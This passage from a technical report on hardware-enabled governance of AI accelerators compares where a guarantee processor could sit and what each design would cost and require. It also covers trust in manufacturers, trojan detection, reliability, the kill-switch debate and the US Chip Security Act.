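| NIC | Still works, because the NIC handles data before it becomes light | Impossible once the network circuits move into the accelerator's package |
| Passive tap | Easier, as fibre replaces copper | Loses any traffic that moves inside |
| Switch | Harder for outsiders to modify, but no harder for its maker | Little |
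| Chiplet, HBM or die | Little | Easier for the manufacturer to add, and harder to attack |
| PCIe card or management module | Little | May lose access if the package has fewer outside connections |

Optics on the accelerator might be no worse for an outsider than today's copper. Kyber's trays plug straight into a circuit board, with no cables between them to cut. Patel and colleagues add that each pair of wires carries data in both directions at once, so a relay would have to separate the two signals before it could read either. If NVLink left the GPU's package as light, the data would travel over fibres that people can physically reach. NVLink encryption would still hide the contents, but a relay could at least delay or block the traffic.

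Placing a guarantee processor at the HBM may also become easier. Jon Peddie Research reports that Feynman will use custom HBM, and the designers of a custom memory stack could put checking logic at the bottom. NVIDIA and the memory makers would decide whether to do so.

NVIDIA's recent Groq 3 LPX system still has a place for an interlock, though such places are disappearing from other systems. The LPX, which NVIDIA planned to ship in the third quarter of 2026, is a rack of 256 inference chips called LPUs. Patel and colleagues explain that an LPU has no PCIe port and reaches both the host CPU and the Ethernet network through an FPGA, which it shares with seven other LPUs. The code and the network traffic therefore already pass through a reconfigurable chip at the point where an interlock would go.

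Only one of an LPU's 95 lanes leads to the FPGA, and the others go directly to other LPUs, so the FPGA handles only a small part of the data. But a guarantee processor could get much more information about the job by checking the program as it comes in through that lane than by checking a GPU's launch commands. Huang described the LPU as "statically compiled", meaning that the compiler fixes the whole schedule in advance, as it does for Graphcore's IPU. This opportunity may not last, because Patel and colleagues expect the Feynman generation's LPU to use NVLink.

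### Moving into the package

If the links move into the package, the guarantee processor could be a chiplet there too. Its design could still be public, and with a UCIe connection the same chiplet might work with accelerators from several companies. It would also use less power than a separate relay. If receiving and resending a bit inside the package takes 1 pJ instead of the 5 pJ assumed earlier, relaying and encrypting a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic would take 48 W instead of 144 W.

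But replacing a faulty chiplet means replacing the whole package. If the chiplet ruined one GPU in 200, at $55,000 each, the average cost would be $275 per GPU. The manufacturer would also assemble the package, so outsiders would have to confirm that it contained the published chiplet and that no wires bypassed it. They could cut open a random sample. If 5% of the packages were wrong, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one. Destroying 100 GPUs would cost $5.5 million, or $5.50 per GPU in a production run of a million. However, the sample would probably miss a single doctored batch of 1,000.

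The optical engine is another candidate, since all data on an optical link passes through it. A Spectrum-X engine handles 3.2 Tb/s each way, so four of them could carry a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic. An engine is also a separate part until late in production. NVIDIA says manufacturers can fully test the optical components before attaching them to the switch chip, and inspectors could examine an engine with encryption circuits at the same stage. The engine would suit encryption better than analysis, because it handles a stream of bits and would not otherwise have to detect where each message begins.

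A processor in the switch would have access to messages that are already sorted, and to the numbers in any sums the switch computes. It would cover many accelerators but miss anything that stays inside each one. Several companies make switches for scale-out networks, so the parties to an agreement could choose among them, but NVIDIA makes every NVLink switch.

Building the guarantee processor into the compute die would avoid the packaging problem and could give it access to data that no link carries. This option would also depend most heavily on the manufacturer, because an independent group can build or check less of the surrounding hardware as the processor moves closer to the calculation. Outsiders would have to trust the manufacturer's design or find a way to inspect it.

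### Drawing the boundary around the rack

The other option is to keep the guarantee processor outside a larger unit, such as a rack, and guard the links that leave it. A Vera Rubin rack's network connections carry about 130 Tb/s each way, equivalent to 162 ports at 800 Gb/s. These ports use Ethernet or InfiniBand, which several companies support, and today's fastest NICs can encrypt at 800 Gb/s. NVLink carries nearly seven times as much data as the network connections, but that data stays inside the rack, so a device outside would not need to keep up with it.

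Larger optical networks can also concentrate the traffic in fewer places. NVIDIA says that 144-port Quantum-X switches can connect over 10,000 GPUs in two layers without bottlenecks. Each switch in the lower layer uses 72 ports for GPUs and 72 for the upper layer. At most, 144 lower switches and 72 upper ones can connect 10,368 GPUs with one port each. All the GPUs' scale-out traffic passes through the lower layer, so inspectors could guard 144 switches instead of 10,368 NIC ports. The cables from the racks to those switches would still need encryption or physical protection, because otherwise an owner could connect two racks directly.

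Optical NVLink between racks would make this arrangement less practical. If the links between the racks of an NVL576 were as fast as the Rubin NVLink links within them, each rack would have the equivalent of another 1,080 ports at its edge. Enclosing all eight racks together would then make more sense, because it would leave about 1,300 ordinary network ports to guard instead of nearly 10,000 NVLink and ordinary network ports.

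A larger enclosure hides more of the training and needs more repairs. If interruptions were as frequent as in Meta's Llama 3 training run, 576 GPUs would be interrupted about every three days, and some interruptions would require opening the enclosure. A boundary around the racks is therefore better suited to rules about total capacity than to rules about what the owner trained.

Any delay to Kyber and the optical NVLink systems would help this approach, because NVIDIA would keep selling 72-GPU racks for longer. According to 龙, SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA to make up for the delay by selling many more of these racks.

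### How long will a retrofit stay useful?

Copper NVLink will probably remain in use after 2028, since Patel and colleagues expect some Feynman racks to use only copper NVLink inside. But an outsider can hardly use it, so how long a retrofit remains usable depends on the host link and the NIC.

According to Epoch AI figures cited by Petrie and Aarne, a hardware generation remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. If Feynman launches during 2028, the generation before it would stay useful until some time between late 2030 and late 2032. An easy retrofit begun today would be ready between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. A device that fits only pre-Feynman hardware could therefore be useful at the frontier for anywhere from almost no time to four years.

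A relay on PCIe has weaker prospects than a guarantee processor in the NIC, because NVIDIA's newest racks already connect their CPUs and GPUs by NVLink-C2C. The relay could still be worthwhile for the many PCIe servers in use. Huang's plans for Feynman still include a separate NIC and a separate data processing unit, so a guarantee processor in the NIC would fit at least one more generation and could remain useful into the early 2030s. If its designers kept the checking circuits separate from the network circuits, they could later reuse the checking circuits in a chiplet or a switch.

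## Why use a separate processor rather than the chip's own security features?

A guarantee processor in a NIC could be ready years before one inside the accelerator. Some parties might prefer a separate chip even if it were ready no sooner, because they would not have to trust the accelerator maker's account of what the guarantee processor does.

The flexHEG *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate, standardised, open-source processor between the accelerator and the outside world. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne wrote that building the hardware into the accelerator's chip or circuit board "would provide the best security and data access". The two views are compatible, because integration protects better against an owner who can attack the hardware in a laboratory, while a separate chip helps when the parties also distrust the company that made the accelerator.

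### A small chip that rivals can examine

A Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, and NVIDIA keeps the design secret. Even if NVIDIA published it, auditors would struggle to rule out a hidden circuit in a chip that large. Petrie and Aarne expect a dedicated guarantee processor to be smaller and simpler. It also doesn't need to be as fast as possible, so its designers can avoid complicated optimizations.

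The minimum size of a guarantee processor depends on how much arithmetic it has to repeat. Petrie and Aarne's target of 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's work would take roughly a billion transistors if the processor used them as efficiently as the GPU does. That many transistors would be a lot to audit, although much of the design would consist of identical blocks.

The same guarantee processor could work with accelerators from several companies. If five companies each released a new accelerator every year, inspectors who relied on built-in security features would have to examine five new designs a year. With a separate processor, they could examine one design thoroughly every few years and then check only how each accelerator connects to it.

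The owner benefits from a public design too. In the 2024 plan, the guarantee processor never sends information out without the owner's permission and review. The owner can compile each firmware update from published source code to confirm that it contains nothing extra.

But a separate chip does not remove the need to trust the accelerator. The accelerator's firmware would run the check that pairs the two chips, and the guarantee processor can only sample what happens inside the package.

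### What the accelerator could do by itself

A built-in system would use the small management processors already on the GPU's die, which have good access to the chip's state and are hard to tamper with. It would avoid the delay and the extra 144 watts that a relay would add. Spreading the security functions throughout the accelerator might also make them harder to disable.

After secure boot, the accelerator could provide attestation, a signed statement of what it has loaded. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were using such features to record how a model was trained.

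1. The CPU and GPU each have a secret key in protected memory. They use these keys to sign a record of the software loaded at the start.
2. They also sign a session key, which then signs any code or data loaded later.
3. The developer gives an auditor the software, the data and the signed logs.
4. The auditor checks that they match, and that the recorded work follows the rules.

An automatic checker could replace the auditor and issue a certificate without revealing the model. This is much quicker to deploy than new hardware, and Petrie and Aarne suggest using it to develop checks for a guarantee processor to run later.

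The records show what ran in the protected environment, but they can't stop a developer from running something else outside it. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose combining the records with the firmware licences described earlier. An accelerator would receive its next licence only after auditors had received evidence about its recent work. In principle, this could restrict future work without new hardware.

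The weak point of the chip's own security features is the manufacturer, which writes the firmware, holds the signing keys and knows the design. A government that could compel the manufacturer could probably change what the chip does. Outsiders may also learn little about a built-in processor. For example, Intel includes its Management Engine on many CPUs for functions such as theft prevention, and Petrie and Aarne describe it as closed-source and obfuscated. Owners also have physical access to the chip, so Petrie and Aarne think the chip's software records may be secure enough for domestic regulation, but probably not against a sophisticated attacker whose physical access is unrestricted.

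A compromise is to put the guarantee processor on the accelerator's die as a separate block with a public design. This would keep most of the security of integration, but auditors would still have to confirm that the finished die contained the published block and that the secret circuits around it could not bypass it or feed it false data.

### Copying the traffic and checking it elsewhere

A passive system avoids putting a shared decision-making device beside the accelerator. In the version from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors check the operator's declarations against tapped traffic in a place both sides trust. That place could contain computers that re-run samples of the work.

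Inspectors would need only about 100 accelerators to repeat 0.1% of the work of 100,000 accelerators of the same type. Using the same type makes rounding differences easier to control, but it means the inspectors' accelerators come from a manufacturer they may distrust. This is less dangerous than trusting the owner's accelerators, because the inspectors can choose their own machines and keep them isolated. To hide a violation, a dishonest manufacturer would have to make the inspectors' machines reproduce the owner's false results.

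| Approach | What the parties have to trust | What it could miss | Can it stop a job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guarantee processor | The small chip, the enclosure, and the absence of any route around the interlock | Work inside the package that leaves little trace on the links | Yes |
| Built-in features | The manufacturer's design, firmware and signing keys | Whatever the manufacturer, or someone who has broken the protections, chooses to hide | Yes, if the firmware requires permission |
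| Taps and trusted computers | The taps' coverage of every cable, and the computers that re-run the samples | Traffic inside a server, and undeclared work that sends little data | No |

A passive system also has less effect on the accelerators. If a tap fails, the record has a gap, but the job continues. However, sensitive code and data have to enter the trusted facility, as they would with Shavit's neutral cluster.

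The parties could use more than one approach. Petrie and Aarne note that someone who wants to avoid detection would have to falsify every independent source of data. For example, inspectors could compare the accelerator's signed records with copies of its network traffic, so that a manufacturer's backdoor alone could not hide a large training run.

### Checking that the chip matches its design

Publishing the design of a guarantee processor would not prove that the factory built it as published. Someone could add a hardware trojan, a hidden circuit that leaks a key or approves a forbidden job when it receives a secret signal. Petrie and Aarne suggest three defences.

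One method is to scan randomly selected chips and compare them with the design. This usually destroys the chip, so it helps if the chip is cheap. If one chip in 1,000 contained a trojan, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Excluding the scans, that would cost $300,000 at the $100 per chip assumed earlier, compared with $165 million for the same number of Rubin GPUs. As with whole packages, a sample would probably miss a small doctored batch.

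Another defence is to use FPGAs. Their uniform structure may make unexpected circuits easier to spot, and anyone can audit the configuration that turns an FPGA into a guarantee processor. The parties could also load different configurations that do the same job. The manufacturer would have trouble placing a useful trojan because it would not know which part of the chip would hold a key or make a decision. But every FPGA has fixed circuits, including those that load the configuration, and the parties would have to examine these too.

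The last defence is the vote among processors from different manufacturers. Aircraft and other safety-critical systems use similar methods to tolerate faults. The amount of protection depends on how many processors must approve a job.

| Approvals required | Corrupt processors needed to approve a forbidden job | Corrupt processors needed to block a permitted job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
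| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Two out of three is the only rule in the table that protects against one corrupt processor in both directions. The circuit that counts the votes must also be trustworthy, but it can be very simple. Voting does not protect against a mistake in the shared firmware, because the mistake would affect all three processors in the same way.

### Have AI-written proofs made the chip cheaper?

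Formal verification can rule out many such mistakes. Engineers write a precise statement of what the system must do and a mathematical proof that the code or circuit always does it. A computer then checks every step of the proof. Each side of an agreement could run its own checker, so it would not matter who wrote the proof, or whether an AI did.

Verifying code used to take a great deal of expert labour. One example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers reported in 2009 that verifying fewer than 10,000 lines of code had taken about 20 person-years.

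AI has since become very good at this kind of work. In October 2026, Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the agents' work exposed errors in it. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of agents under one researcher did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Proving that a small security processor's firmware meets its specification is a different task, but it seems unlikely to still take decades of labour.

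Even a tenfold reduction in engineering work would save only about $7 per device. At the $400,000 per engineer-year assumed earlier, 20 engineer-years cost $8 million, or $8 for each of a million devices.

Speed matters more, because the 2024 plan allows for a mandatory firmware update every three months, and a proof that took years would be out of date before anyone finished it. If AI can repair a proof in days, every update could come with a new one. If proofs were easy to produce, it might also be safe to use more complicated firmware, such as the checks on compute graphs.

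Someone still has to decide what to prove, and there is no agreed statement of what counts as one training run, as there is of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof about the design also cannot show that the factory built the chip as designed, or that the chip will behave correctly when an attacker disturbs its voltage. Attackers can also use AI, as the withdrawal of HAWK showed.

Built-in processors can also be formally verified. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on NVIDIA's on-die microcontrollers appears to be formally verified already. But outsiders can repeat the verification only if they have the code and the proof, and can confirm that the chip runs that code.

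### One more part that can fail

An extra chip needs its own power supply, connectors and firmware, and a fault in any of them could interrupt a job. Developers already tolerate some unreliability. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions, or about one for every five years of GPU time.

If each GPU had a guarantee processor, keeping the processors' failures to a tenth of that total would require each one to fail no more than about once every 51 years. That seems achievable for a simple chip, but the connectors and tamper sensors would have to be just as reliable.

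Using groups of three processors with a majority vote would greatly reduce stoppages. If each processor failed once every 51 years on average, about 2.6 would fail each day across the whole run, but the other two in the group could keep working. If technicians replaced each failed processor within 30 days, and failures were independent, a second failure in the same group would interrupt the run only about once every four months. However, technicians would have to open two or three secure enclosures a day.

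Spare processors inside each enclosure would reduce that work. False alarms from a tamper sensor are harder to deal with, because they could destroy the accelerator. If each enclosure had one false alarm every 1,000 years, an owner of 16,000 Rubin GPUs would lose about 16 a year, worth $880,000.

Built-in features need no extra connector and may therefore fail less often. But if a circuit on the die fails permanently, the owner may have to replace the whole GPU, whereas a technician might replace a separate guarantee processor for a few hundred dollars. A passive tap poses the least risk to reliability, if its splitter leaves enough light for the original link.

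### Would it be a kill switch?

The owner also has to worry about deliberate interruptions. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA's executives over possible "tracking and positioning" features in the H20, a GPU the company made for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that NVIDIA published its reply in English and Chinese. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

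The reply, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that the company's GPUs contain any such features and argues that they never should. NVIDIA also aimed it at US policymakers, some of whom wanted the power to disable GPUs remotely. Reber calls a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

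Part of this objection concerns secrecy and does not apply to a guarantee processor with a public design. Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to read them itself. The government kept Clipper's cipher secret, and two of its agencies were to hold the keys. Under the 2024 flexHEG plan, the design would be public, no agency would hold a key to the owner's data, and several parties would have to sign every change to the rules.

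Reber's warning about single points of failure is more serious. A guarantee processor that enforces rules is meant to be beyond the owner's control, and it can stop or even destroy the accelerator. A flaw in firmware shared by every guarantee processor could let an attacker shut down all the accelerators.

Requiring several signatures reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If five of seven states had to sign each update, any five could impose a harmful rule on the other two, and any three could block an update by refusing to sign. If accelerators stopped working without regular updates, those three could shut down everyone's data centres, including their own. Raising the number of required signatures would make harmful rules harder to impose but updates easier to block.

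Petrie and colleagues intended the permanently approved basic rules described earlier partly to give owners a way out if updates become increasingly restrictive. Owners who fell back on those rules would lose their large clusters but could keep running small jobs. To a company that needs large clusters to train frontier models, losing them might still feel like a kill switch.

A guarantee processor that only signs statements about past work largely avoids the problem, since it cannot stop anything. The owner could choose whether to share those statements, and would face whatever consequences the agreement set for refusing. This version is closer to the optional monitoring software that NVIDIA accepts than to a kill switch, because that software works with the user's knowledge and consent.

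NVIDIA has since moved partly away from purely optional tools. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them verify the identity and location of their GPUs for US government audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free, open-source service that also monitors the GPUs' health and cryptographically checks their integrity.

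None of these functions disables a GPU, so the requirement doesn't contradict what Reber wrote about kill switches. But the software is no longer fully optional for these customers, and the signed reports still depend on NVIDIA's hardware. A Chinese regulator who distrusted the H20 would have little reason to trust NVIDIA's account of its own GPUs, and an American regulator would probably distrust attestation from Huawei's accelerators too. In an agreement between the two countries, this distrust would be the best reason to pay for a separate chip.

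### What would the Chip Security Act require?

US lawmakers are currently more concerned with where accelerators are than with what they compute. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The Chip Security Act is meant to detect illegal diversion of chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". It could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic inspections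 of the buyer's site would also count. Rehman objects that an owner could move chips before a periodic inspection, and would prefer random inspections.

Another option is a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from no more than 100 km away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive early without moving the chip's key. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A location check could therefore show that a chip had left Singapore for mainland China, but it could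 not distinguish neighbouring data centres or reveal who was using the chip. NVIDIA supports the necessary attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so older ones would need another method.

The bill is close to becoming law. Lawmakers added it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill during the summer, and Beijing denounced the US measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that Congress was expected to release the full defence bill within days. McGuire expects all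 three measures to pass by the end of the year (2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The final wording could still differ from the March version.

The provisions Rehman quotes would not require a guarantee processor or any check on what an accelerator computes. The law could still benefit flexHEG indirectly, since a reliable hardware identity would also help pair an accelerator with its guarantee processor. But the March version calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. That favours features NVIDIA already ships, such as attestation and Fleet Intelligence, over a separate processor that nobody has yet demonstrated in an accelerator's data path.
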